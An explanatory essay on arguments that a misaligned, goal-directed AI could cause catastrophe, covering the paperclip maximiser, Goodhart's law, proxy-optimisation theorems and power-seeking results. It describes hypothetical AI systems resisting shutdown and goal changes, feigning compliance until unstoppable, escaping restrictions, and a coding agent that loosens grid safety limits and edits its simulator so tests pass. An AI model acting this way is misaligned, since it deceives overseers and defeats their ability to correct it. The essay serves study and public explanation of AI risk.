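# How a misaligned goal-directed AI could cause catastrophe, and how the argument is explained to the public

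## What is a misaligned, goal-directed AI, and what counts as catastrophe?

Some AI researchers and philosophers argue that a sufficiently capable artificial intelligence could destroy humanity, or permanently end human control over the future, even if nobody built it to do harm. In their scenario, people give a machine a task, it carries out the task more effectively and more literally than they expected, and they notice the difference too late to stop it. The mathematician Norbert Wiener published a version of this worry in 1960. In 2003, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced its best-known illustration, a machine that makes paperclips. Critics dispute nearly every step of the argument, and both sides rely on a few terms that people use loosely in everyday speech.

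### Objectives and the systems that pursue them

A system's objective is the result its behaviour serves, either because the system plans for that result or because training favoured whatever behaviour produced it. For a car's navigation system, the objective is usually the shortest travel time to an address. A goal-directed system chooses actions for their expected effect on an outcome and changes course when something blocks it, as the navigation system does when a road closes and it finds another route. *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents*, a summary by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, defines such a system more strictly, as one that systematically picks actions that make some states of the world more probable than others. *The Problem*, a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the chess program Stockfish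 as a pure example, because it changes its tactics with every obstacle but keeps trying to win whatever its opponent does.

Misalignment is a difference between the objective a system pursues and what its designers or users want. For example, a driver towing a caravan wants an easy journey, but a navigation system that ranks routes by travel time may be working correctly when it picks a farm track.

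An objective is unbounded if more resources or effort can always advance it further. "Increase the company's revenue" is unbounded, while "fill the bath to the line" is finished once the water reaches the line. AI Impacts uses the revenue example, supposing that a powerful system with this sole objective might be very valuable to its owner for a time, while it accumulated power and disregarded ethics, except for laws it still had too much to lose by breaking.

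These definitions don't refer to feelings. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat "Will AI hate humanity?" as the wrong question, because a badly specified objective can produce dangerous behaviour without any hostility. In this literature, verbs such as "pursue" and "seek" describe patterns of behaviour and don't imply an inner life.

### How an objective comes out wrong

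The designers may specify a poor proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want. John Danaher retells an example from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* in a commentary for the IEET, a technology-ethics institute. In it, programmers keep revising an AI's instructions, but each revision closes only the loophole they have thought of. They first tell the AI to make people smile, with jokes in mind, but it can do this more efficiently by paralysing everyone's face into a grin. When they forbid it to interfere with facial muscles, it can stimulate the part of the brain that controls those muscles instead. When they change the instruction to "make us happy", it can put electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres.

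A proxy like this can look sound for a long time. In an extract from the same book, *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an AI has the goal of making its project's sponsor happy. While the system is weak, its only available method is to be useful, so it answers questions well and earns money, and its record improves as it grows more capable. The electrodes come later, once the system can work out that option. Its good record showed that the intended methods were the only ones within reach, and very little about the objective. (Why hard optimisation pulls a proxy away from its target also has a mathematical treatment.)

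Bostrom accepts that a very clever AI whose final goal is to make people happy might know what its makers meant, but its goal is still "not to do what the programmers meant when they wrote the code". It would mainly use its knowledge of their intention to appear to comply until nobody could interfere. Danaher reports an objection from another critic, Richard Loosemore, that this worry assumes a particular style of AI, which developers need not build. The objection has some force, since developers train current systems and see what results, rather than writing their goals line by line.

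Even when designers specify exactly the right objective, training can produce a system with a different objective that merely coincided with the right one during training. Suppose engineers reward a warehouse robot for fetching urgent parcels, and every urgent parcel in the training warehouse happens to have a red label. A robot that has learned to fetch urgent parcels and a robot that has learned to fetch red labels earn identical scores. They start to behave differently when they are moved to a warehouse that labels its parcels differently, and rewording the instruction would not have prevented this.

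Researchers call choosing the right objective "outer alignment" and getting the system to adopt that objective "inner alignment." MIRI considers inner alignment the more fundamental problem. It thinks developers cannot yet cause a disaster by building an AI that faithfully pursues a badly chosen objective, because they have no way to make an AI reliably pursue any objective they choose. It expects that AI could in principle be built without this defect, but does not expect anyone to find a way soon.

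### The paperclip story and its forerunners

Tales of servants who follow orders too literally are much older than computers, and Wiener was among the first to apply them to intelligent machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he recalled the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom fetches water until it nearly drowns him, and W. W. Jacobs's story of the monkey's paw, in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. In Wiener's industrial example, a bottle factory run for maximum productivity bankrupts its owner with unsaleable stock before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. In his military example, a machine learns from war games whose rules of victory differ from what a country really wants, and may win on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener was equally worried about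 the speed of machines, and argued that people who cannot interfere in time must make sure beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they truly desire.

Marvin Minsky, a founder of MIT's AI laboratory, cited the same two tales. Minsky (1984), in an epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel *True Names*, warned that the more freedom we give a servant to choose its means, the more we risk discovering too late that it has misunderstood us. He reserved the phrase "ultimate risk" for programs that make themselves more powerful, where the slightest accident of careless design could put the machine's goals ahead of ours. People also often credit Minsky with a story in which an AI sets out to prove the Riemann hypothesis (a problem about prime numbers, open until an AI-assisted proof in November 2026), turns the solar system into computing hardware and exterminates humanity along the way.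 Alignment Forum's *riemann hypothesis catastrophe* says only that the story is "possibly" his, and the 1984 epilogue contains no such story.

Bostrom's version is the one that caught on. It first appeared as a few sentences in his *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), and he expanded it in his 2014 book and in interviews. A well-meaning team builds a superintelligence, which Bostrom defines as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. (The chess computer Deep Blue fails that test, and so do corporations, which he thinks are too loosely integrated to count as intellects.) The team makes a mistake in the goal system, and the machine's one top goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It resists every attempt to change that goal, since a machine with some other goal would make fewer paperclips. It has reason to get rid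 of people because they might switch it off and because it can use the atoms in their bodies. Bostrom gives both reasons in *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, an interview with his publisher, Oxford University Press. The machine turns the Earth into paperclips and the means of making them, then expands into space and converts "increasingly large chunks of the observable universe", in the 2014 wording quoted in Rhizome's *Bostrom's Basilisk*.

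An objective can be unbounded in practice even if it includes a number. Bostrom's 2014 book argues that a machine told to make a million paperclips would have reason to keep working after it had made them. A machine that reasons in probabilities never becomes completely certain that it has reached the target, because its sensors might be faulty or its count wrong. If its objective rewards only reaching the target, then recounting, making spares and building a bigger computer to look for obscure errors will always score slightly higher than stopping. *Superintelligence 12* (Katja Grace, 2014), a set of notes for a reading group on the book, gives the same argument for a machine that has to make only ten. Bostrom does not think it would be enough to let the machine stop at 95 per cent confidence, because nothing guarantees that it would reach 95 per cent by a method people would find sensible.

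Danaher says he does not know what to make of this reasoning. It assumes a machine for which a tiny gain in its probability of success justifies using any amount of resources, and many objectives would not justify that. Grace mentions risk-averse preferences, short time horizons and goals that take few resources to fulfil, all of which make vast investments in infrastructure less worthwhile.

The paperclip story also comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, who mentioned such a machine on a mailing list in 2003. According to LessWrong's *paperclip maximizer*, he has since explained that he meant a failure of inner alignment, in which the makers gave the machine some other goal but its internal processes settled on an arbitrary one, whereas in Bostrom's version the programmers make a design error. Paperclips work well as an example because nobody has strong feelings about them,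 but critics doubt that the machine resembles anything people would actually build.

### Clever machines with stupid goals

A reader named Martin Tornberg commented below Bostrom's interview that no superhuman intelligence would set out to maximise paperclips, because that is not even a remotely intelligent goal. Many people will share his objection.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that a high level of intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map of his 2014 book, states that cognitive abilities "do not determine" the specific final goals that a system pursues. Intelligence here means skill at finding means to an end, so Stockfish could become far stronger at chess and still aim only for checkmate. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to answer ethical questions better than people can, to the extent that ethics is a matter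 of evidence and reasoning. This is consistent with the thesis, because a machine could know what is right and have a goal that gives it no reason to act on that knowledge.

The thesis concerns what is possible and gives no reason to think a bad goal is likely. Bostrom's 2003 paper introduces the paperclip machine directly after a superintelligence whose highest goal is to serve humanity, and presents both as possible. The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom Grace quotes as an opponent, accepts nearly all of the thesis, writing that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence itself". But he argues that the urge to dominate comes from natural selection in one species of primate, and he sees no reason why an intelligent machine would have it. Bostrom would reply that the machine needs no such urge if control over people is useful for making paperclips. The two disagree about whether domination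 has to be a final goal or can arise as a means to another goal.

### Three endpoints

Bostrom in 2002 and the philosopher Toby Ord in 2020 both used "existential catastrophe" broadly, to cover both extinction and the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. Sienicki and Sienicki divide such catastrophes into three outcomes. Human extinction means no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. Irreversible collapse of civilisation means people may survive but have permanently lost the capacity to preserve or rebuild a viable civilisation. Permanent disempowerment means humanity has lost meaningful influence over its long-term course and any realistic way of regaining it, though people may still be numerous and well off.

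Evidence that an AI could cause one of these outcomes does not establish that it could cause the others. Suppose someone showed that an AI could disable the world's power grids and payment systems for a year, which might kill billions. To establish irreversible collapse, they would still have to explain why the survivors could never rebuild. Even a century of ruin would not count if recovery remained possible. To establish extinction, they would have to explain why scattered populations, some of which depend little on modern infrastructure, would all die too. Disempowerment could happen without a disaster or any deaths. It would be complete if machines made every consequential decision and nobody could ever reverse the arrangement, so evidence that it was coming would not be evidence that people would die.

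Sienicki and Sienicki put the bookkeeping into a formula. Let C be a civilisation-scale catastrophe that AI brings about, let E be the arrival of at least one of the three endpoints, and let Q be the probability of escaping all three once C has happened. Then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C).

If, to use invented numbers, the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent and the chance of escape afterwards is 90 per cent, they contribute 2 per cent to the total. The last term, which includes a gradual and permanent loss of control, is added to this. Anyone who argues only about disasters implicitly assumes that this term is zero.

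Writers do not always mean the same thing by "catastrophe." MIRI predicts extinction. AI Impacts describes an "extinction-level bad" future, which could include one where people survive but the machines' goals prevail.

### The chain

With these terms in place, the argument has five links.

1. A capable agent exists. People build a goal-directed system, or a population of them, that outperforms humans at the tasks that matter for gaining power.
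2. Its objective is wrong and unbounded.
3. It gathers resources, such as money, energy and computing power, because these help with almost any unbounded objective.
4. People cannot stop it, either because they notice too late or because the system outmanoeuvres them.
5. Human life fails, as a side effect of what the system is doing or because the system acts in order to kill.

The third link rests on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would share many intermediate ones. In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom connect this link to the fifth by arguing that a superintelligent machine with almost any final goal would have a use for the resources people depend on.

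Published versions of the argument rest on different assumptions. Danaher's reconstruction of Bostrom's version assumes that a single superintelligence moves first and gains a decisive advantage over every rival. AI Impacts does not assume this, since many superhuman systems might gradually accumulate power by being better at it than people are. It calls the argument "suggestive but not watertight", and most of its objections are to particular steps. For instance, goal-directedness comes in degrees, and the AI that businesses want to buy may be more like a horse, which is useful but only weakly goal-directed, than like the chess engine Stockfish. Human values already vary a good deal, so an imperfectly trained system's values might still fall within the range that people live with. People trying to stop a misaligned AI would also have the latest technology, including other AI systems. AI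 Impacts adds that the argument seems to apply to corporations, so its defenders need to explain why corporations are not an existential risk.

The conclusion needs all five links, so doubts about each one compound. Someone who gives each link an 80 per cent chance, assuming the previous ones hold, should give the whole chain about 33 per cent, which is far from certain but still alarming. One of the three endpoints, permanent disempowerment, doesn't require the fifth link. It happens if the first four hold and people never regain control. The fifth link determines whether they also die.

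## Why would an unbounded objective do damage nobody asked for?

The second link of the argument is an objective that is both wrong and unbounded. Several mathematical results show that pursuing a nearly right objective can help for a while and then do harm, and that the harm grows with the power of the machine. A machine that pursues nine tenths of what people want may therefore not deliver even roughly nine tenths of the benefit. These results rest on assumptions, some of which are much easier to believe than others.

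### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it to control the economy. "Goodhart's law" now refers to any case in which a measure stops tracking what we want when somebody optimises it hard. For example, a school that pays teachers according to test results may get higher scores without educating children better.

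*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms behind such failures. The simplest, called regressional, comes from noise. A university that admits the applicants with the highest exam marks selects partly for ability and partly for luck on the day, so its new students will be a little less able than their marks suggest. In the extremal kind, optimisation pushes the world into conditions where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. A wind gauge may be accurate in ordinary weather but read too low in winds beyond its design limit, so damage predictions based on it will be too low in the worst storms. In the causal kind, the act of optimising breaks the link, as when a teacher raises marks by rewriting them. In the adversarial kind, somebody else games the measure. In the usual example, which may not be true, British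 officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people started breeding cobras to collect it.

Noise alone need not do much harm. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an online mathematical essay, treats the proxy as the true value plus an independent error. If very large errors are extremely rare, people can safely select for the proxy as hard as they like. If large errors are more common (a "heavy-tailed" error), the highest-scoring options tend to have the biggest errors, and selecting hard for the proxy stops helping. A reviewer of the essay found the independence assumption implausible, because the usual worry is about a proxy that behaves differently in unfamiliar conditions. If the reviewer is right, the extremal mechanism matters most for AI, since a powerful optimiser would tend to take the world into such conditions.

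The pattern also appears in experiments with reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* reports that, across a wide range of environments, optimising an imperfect reward beyond a critical point often made performance on the true objective worse.

### What the proxy leaves out

Suppose a city divides a budget of 100 between transport, x, and clean water, y. The true value to its residents is ln x + ln y, where ln is the natural logarithm. An extra unit of either is worth a lot when there is little of it and not much when there is plenty, and the total value falls without limit as either amount approaches zero. The city gives control of the budget to a machine whose only objective is to maximize x.

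| Transport (x), which is also the proxy score | Water (y) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 6.80 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.82 |
| 90 | 10 | 6.80 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.60 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

If the city starts at the top of the table, every transfer up to the even split raises both the proxy and the true value, so the residents have good reason to trust the machine. After that, transport keeps improving while the residents lose. When transport reaches 90, they are back where they started, and losing the last few units of water harms them more than all the earlier losses. The machine's objective doesn't penalize spending on water, but the machine cuts it because the money could go to transport.

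Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version. They model the world as a set of attributes that people value, all of which draw on limited resources, and give a machine a proxy objective that covers only some of them. If the machine's optimisation settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. The proof is short. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on something the proxy counts, and score higher, so the optimisation would not have settled yet.

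The paper's main theorem gives conditions under which true value eventually falls below any given level, whichever attributes the proxy includes and however the machine pursues it. One condition is that, for any level of value, the set of worlds that are at least that good and that the available resources allow is compact. Roughly, nobody can keep moving in one direction forever without either running out of resources or dropping below that level. The other condition is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. Diminishing returns guarantee compactness under some technical conditions, such as that the values of different attributes add together. The city's budget qualifies, but it would not if the residents valued x + y, because every split would then be worth 100 and they could lose all their water without minding. The theorem therefore requires things that people cannot freely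 trade for one another.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they put only the first two in the proxy because the others are hard to measure. True value is the sum of the four attributes, and because attention is limited, their squares can add up to at most 100. The best mix has 5 of each, for a total of 20. Putting everything into revenue and engagement gives about 7.1 of each, for a total of 14.1 if the other two stop at zero, and less if they can turn negative. In their simulation, true value rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly, and people eventually end up worse off than at the start whichever two attributes are in the proxy.

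The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, accepts the basic worry, which he also finds in the AI researcher Stuart Russell's remark that such an optimiser "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". But he thinks compactness is the wrong condition. It is too weak to guarantee harm unless the omitted attributes can fall a long way. Suppose the city's law reserves 10 units for water and the city starts with only 5 units of transport. The machine ends with 90 units of transport and 10 of water, which raises true value from 6.16 to 6.80 and leaves the residents better off.

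Neth also thinks compactness is too strong, because it rules out any scale of value that has a bottom. In the city, multiplying x by y ranks all the splits in the same order as adding their logarithms, but the product cannot fall below zero. Losses on that scale are limited, although the residents are no better off, so whether an outcome counts as "arbitrarily bad" depends partly on the choice of scale.

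Neth proposes a condition, Actual Balance, which holds if some attribute left out of the machine's objective is above its minimum today, and every attainable world with that attribute at its minimum would be worse than today's. Under this condition, a machine that maximises a fixed proxy eventually leaves people worse off than if they had never switched it on. The condition is easy to accept for something like breathable air. However, the conclusion is weaker than Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's, since "worse than today" need not mean catastrophe. Neth also stresses that the result concerns the long run and doesn't establish how quickly the harm would occur.

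An otherwise correct proxy can also have this effect if it adds a small reward for something that is useful only as a means. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which reaching the real goal gives a large reward, M, after which the agent spends a very long time in an ordinary state. Staying at the intermediate step gives only M/20, but at every moment. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that M is 100 and the wait lasts 1,000 steps with no reward. Going for the real goal then averages about 0.1 per step, while staying at the intermediate step averages 5. An agent that maximises its average reward will therefore stay there and never go for the real goal.

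### How much would a designer have to specify?

Designers could respond by putting more into the objective. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to work out how much more designers would need to include. They study consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes regardless of how the system achieves them. They contrast these with deontological objectives, which score the actions themselves, as when developers train a system to imitate people. Consequentialist objectives are attractive because a designer can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one, but they also leave the choice of method to the machine.

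In the model, the designer's true preferences give every outcome a reward between −1 and 1. The designer passes on a proxy, and a very capable agent, which knows how its environment works, picks whatever policy has the highest expected proxy reward. Performance is catastrophic if its expected value falls below a threshold between two baselines. The "contemporary value" is the best expected result of a policy that contains no information about the world or the designer's wishes. A humanoid robot with an untrained neural network would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The "primordial value" is the best expected result of competently pursuing an objective that contains no such information. A superintelligent robot that maximised some random function of its camera images might rearrange the world until it looked nothing like the one we know.

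The threshold can be anywhere in that gap, so "catastrophe" here can mean anything from doing somewhat worse than an idle machine to doing almost as badly as a machine with an arbitrary goal. It is not the same as extinction, collapse or disempowerment. In the paper's example, a coding agent maintains an electricity grid's software and is rewarded for few outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them and edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. These changes risk a huge blackout, whereas an incompetent agent would have struggled to get any change accepted.

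Their main theorem says that, to avoid catastrophe, the proxy must contain at least a certain amount of information about the designer's true preferences. In bits, the minimum is

(1/p) × [V log₂(V/ε) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − ε))].

V is the safety threshold, and ε is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the reward behind it. The expression in square brackets, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart V and ε are, and it grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The remaining term, p, is the probability that a capable agent would achieve the easiest outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. The designer has to identify a safe outcome, but that outcome may turn out to be impossible, so the proxy needs alternatives to fall back on, and roughly 1/p of them are enough.

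With a threshold of 0.5 and an ε of 0.01, the bracketed term is 2.33 bits. If p is one half, the bound is under 5 bits, which is too small to be an obstacle. If p is one in a million, the bound is 2.33 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, the size of a small photograph. Even if p is one in a billion, it is about 290 megabytes, which is smaller than a feature film.

Marklund and colleagues base "prohibitive" on a different estimate. Each outcome in the grid example is a full record of future prompts, data and logs, so specifying one might take terabytes, and a contingency plan might need millions or billions of them. But a terabyte is the information needed to pick out one particular record, while the theorem requires only enough to pick out some safe record. If one record in a hundred were safe, that would take fewer than seven bits, however long the records were. For the bracket to reach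 a terabyte with the threshold at 0.5, ε would have to be about one divided by 2 to the power of 16 trillion. Marklund and colleagues could reply that sensible records are that rare, because most terabyte-long records are gibberish. That may be true, but it is an additional premise, and it accounts for most of the size of their estimate.

The theorem also assumes that rewards are independent across outcomes. Taken literally, this means that if a designer approves of a day when the grid ran smoothly, the agent learns nothing about a day that differs only in one timestamp in the log. No simple rule, such as "keep the hospitals powered", could then cover more than one outcome. People don't have preferences like that, and systems that learn from human feedback work only because preferences generalise.

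Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into groups. Rewards are identical within each group and independent between groups, and p becomes the chance of reaching at least one outcome in a group. They argue that this barely helps, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable together or not at all. The size of the bound depends heavily on that claim. For example, a group might contain 1,000 similar outcomes, each attainable in one environment out of a thousand. If they are all attainable in the same environments, the agent can reach the group one time in a thousand, and the bound is 2,330 bits. If each is attainable independently of the others, the agent can reach at least one of them about 63 per cent of the time, and the bound drops below 4 bits. The second figure is more plausible for broad groups such as "the lights stay on and nobody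 gets hurt", because there are many different ways to reach them.

The theorem also assumes that the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment. Language models learn what people want largely from the same text that teaches them about the world, so it's unclear how well the theorem describes them. "Prohibitively large" therefore doesn't follow from the theorem alone, but it does follow if safe outcomes are astronomically rare and knowledge about some of them transfers poorly to others that the agent can reach. Even if the lower bound is small, specifying a safe objective may still be hard.

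The same paper has a more hopeful result, called Goldilocks' law. Even if the designer can convey only a few bits about what people want, there is some proxy and some level of optimisation pressure at which the agent does better than the contemporary value, provided that some uninformed policies are better than others. The agent in this result is penalised for straying from harmless, uninformed behaviour. In the city example, a machine that could move no more than 40 units would have stopped at the ideal split. The theorem doesn't specify the right level or guarantee a large gain. Developers already limit optimisation in a similar way when they keep a language model close to its original version during later training, or stop training early. The drawback is that an agent that stays close to ordinary behaviour is less likely to find the cure for cancer that made consequentialist objectives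 attractive.

### From damage to extinction

None of these theorems shows that people would die. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) state the missing claim as a hypothesis, the extinction-level version of Goodhart's law, which holds that humanity would die out if a machine pursued virtually any goal specification to the extreme. They take no position on whether it is true.

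Kovarik and colleagues start from the difficulty of defining "happiness" or "being alive" in terms of physics, which they say makes any specification of human values imperfect. In their argument, the machine then takes its surroundings apart for resources, and people die from the disruption or because the machine removes them before they object. They also argue that restrictions will by default fail against a sufficiently powerful machine. They imagine a robot whose owners draw a chalk circle around it and tell it to stay inside. The robot could persuade a person to act on its behalf, build a second robot that has no such orders, rub out the chalk, or do something nobody had thought of.

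The hypothesis depends heavily on the phrase "to the extreme", but it doesn't specify how much optimisation that would take or whether any real machine could manage it. *Formalising Catastrophic Goodhart*, a series of online posts, separates arbitrarily powerful optimisation from the amount we should expect in practice. A sceptic can agree that a city with no water cannot survive and still doubt that any machine will get control of the last ten units.

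Kovarik and colleagues then ask what sort of mathematical model could test the hypothesis. It cannot treat the concepts people care about as basic elements, because that would remove the difficulty of defining them. It must be possible to modify or dismantle virtually everything in the modelled world, and some outcome must represent extinction. The model must also contain at least one way around restrictions, such as other agents that the machine can influence or possibilities its designers did not foresee. Finally, to prove anything, experts must be able to find the machine's near-optimal strategies, but each of the other requirements makes this harder. A perfect simulation of the real world would meet every requirement except solvability. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model is solvable but fails several of the others, since human well-being can be a basic quantity in it and the machine stands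 outside the world it optimises.

They conclude that AI might be able to cause extinction by a process that is "invisible" to current scientific methods, because models simple enough to analyse leave it out and a realistic experiment might mean building the dangerous machine. They allow that researchers might still split the question into parts and model each one separately. If the process is invisible in this way, the lack of a proof that AI could cause extinction is weak evidence of safety and no evidence of danger, and a hypothesis that no tractable model can test has to rest on informal argument.

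### A goal of 100 paperclips

Bostrom argued that even a modest objective, such as making 100 paperclips, could keep a maximiser working indefinitely, because it would never be completely certain it had finished. Suppose the objective is worth 1 if at least 100 paperclips exist and 0 otherwise, and that after making them the machine is 99 per cent sure of its count. Stopping then has an expected value of 0.99. If each recount removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt, one recount raises the expected value to 0.999 and a second raises it to 0.9999. The gains shrink but never reach zero, and the objective doesn't penalise further work, so the machine keeps going. Marklund and colleagues' theorem also applies to bounded goals, since it covers proxies that have a best possible outcome.

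The simplest fix is to subtract a penalty for effort from the machine's score. If each recount carries a penalty of 0.0001, the machine stops after two, because the first adds 0.009 to the score and the second 0.0009, but a third would add only 0.00009. This works as long as the penalty covers everything that matters. If it covers only electricity and time, the machine will prefer methods that use little of either but use up or damage something the designers left out, as in the city example.

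Satisficing means accepting any plan that is good enough, as in the 95 per cent rule that Bostrom thought inadequate. A satisficer has no reason to pursue tiny further gains, and for many everyday tasks that may be enough. But bending some wire, building a factory the size of a country, and building a second machine that is a maximiser can all be good enough plans. Which one the satisficer picks depends on the order in which it considers them, so the rule alone does not make it safe.

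Quantilising, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, deals with that more directly. The designer starts with a source of ordinary actions, such as those a human worker might take, ranks them by the proxy, and has the machine choose at random from the top slice. If the slice is the top 1 per cent, no action becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was before. So if human workers would cause a disaster once in a billion decisions, the quantiliser would cause one at most once in ten million. That guarantee holds even if nobody knows what is wrong with the proxy, but it depends on how safe the source of actions is. It also weakens with repetition, because ten thousand such decisions raise the risk to as much as one in a thousand. With a 1 per cent slice, the quantiliser does only about as well as the best of a hundred human attempts. A thinner slice would improve its results but loosen the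 guarantee in proportion.

An impact penalty discourages the machine from changing things outside its task. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse the ideal form, in which the machine leaves every omitted attribute unchanged. With a suitable proxy, every gain in the proxy is then a gain in true value. If the city has 10 units in transport, 50 in water and 40 unspent, the machine can safely spend the 40 on transport and reach the best split. But if the city starts with 10 in transport, 90 in water and none unspent, the machine can do nothing, even though moving money from water to transport would help everyone. The penalty is also hard to build in practice, because designers must protect many attributes they cannot list. Researchers have tried penalising any change to the overall state of the world, but that also penalises large beneficial changes, such as a cure for cancer.

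Weak machines can also do damage together. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) describes agents that are each too weak to push a system past the point where their measures stop working, but can do so as a group. Suppose a city spends 10 units of its budget on transport and 90 on water, and nine machines may each move 10 units from water to transport. Any one of them acting alone improves the split, and four of them make it ideal, but all nine leave nothing for water.

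Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's other remedy is for people to keep revising the proxy. They show that this can produce steady improvement if people always target the attributes that matter most at the time, if the machine wastes nothing, and if it changes the world slowly enough for people to react. Combining this with the ideal impact penalty leads to the best attainable world. Neth objects that the method requires people to measure every attribute and how much it matters, when they used a proxy because they couldn't do that. He suggests a less demanding method, "chill optimisation", in which people run the machine, stop it when things seem to be getting worse, and try a better proxy. People then need to know only whether life is improving, although even that can be hard to judge when the harm is delayed or has several possible causes. They also need a machine that will let them switch it off,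 and a maximiser that expects a higher score from staying on has a reason to prevent that.

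## Why would such a system gather resources and resist being stopped?

Suppose a machine's only objective is to calculate as many digits of pi as it can. It will calculate more digits if it stays switched on, and more still if it has a second data centre, so it has a reason to protect its power supply and acquire computers, even though its objective doesn't include survival or wealth. The third link in the chain depends on instrumental convergence, which extends this reasoning to most other final goals. The chain needs more than that, because an agent with a reason to do these things may have a stronger reason not to.

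### Deriving the means from the goal

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that AI systems with harmless goals could still do harm, because sufficiently advanced systems would tend to improve themselves, protect themselves and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, disliked the word because it suggests an inner urge. Nobody would say that people have a drive to file tax returns, even though filing them helps with most of their other aims.

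Bostrom derives each instrumental goal from the final one. If engineers switch the pi machine off tonight, it will calculate no digits tomorrow, so it has a reason to keep running. It need not stay on the same hardware, since a copy running elsewhere would produce the same digits. If the engineers instead changed its objective to calculating the square root of two, it would also produce fewer digits of pi, and its current objective determines whether it resists the change. Bostrom allows exceptions, such as an agent that might adopt the goal of keeping its promises, and let others inspect that goal, so that they would trust it enough to make deals.

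Better algorithms would raise the count too, which gives the machine a reason to improve its own abilities. But greater ability has drawbacks, and an agent with reliable expert advice may need little intelligence of its own. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its brain.

Matter and energy can become computers, spare copies or defences, and Bostrom expects a technologically mature agent to acquire them easily. Launching a single self-replicating probe could begin colonising much of the universe, so even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use distant resources to guard it. He adds that expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks such technology or competes with equally powerful agents.

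### Counting goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this reasoning into a theorem. A small decision tree contains the main idea. An agent has two options:

- Shut down, which leads to outcome O.
- Stay on, and then pick outcome A, B or C.

Suppose we know only that the agent ranks the four outcomes from best to worst. Of the 24 possible rankings, six put O first, and an agent with one of those shuts down. An agent with any of the other 18 stays on, although what it does next depends on its ranking. If the ranking is drawn at random, the agent therefore stays on three times in four. If staying on led to a choice of 1,000 outcomes, the agent would stay on about 99.9 per cent of the time.

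Turner and colleagues prove their version for Markov decision processes, models in which an agent moves between states and collects a reward that depends on its current state. They take any assignment of rewards to states and consider every way of reshuffling those rewards, without assuming that every goal is equally likely. If the options one action opens up include a copy of the options another opens up, with the states relabelled, then under certain conditions at least as many reshufflings favour the first action as the second. An "off" state leads nowhere else, so agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future tend to avoid it. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, most ways of assigning rewards favour escaping the ghosts, even though most of those assignments look nothing like the game's own scoring.

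Their measure of an agent's power in a state s is

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average, over possible goals, of [V(s) − R(s)].

V(s) is the most reward the agent can expect from s onwards, R(s) is the reward it already gets for being in s, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight it gives to each step relative to the one before. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the "off" state has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. A state from which the agent can settle permanently in either of two places has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. "Power" here means being well placed to achieve many goals, and does not measure control over people.

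The theorem covers only agents that behave optimally, in environments with a finite number of states that they can fully observe. Learned systems rarely behave optimally in complicated settings, though Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to generalise. The result also depends on how much the agent values future rewards. When γ is zero, the agent considers only the next state, so having more options later gives an action no advantage. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents would hoard resources at other agents' expense.

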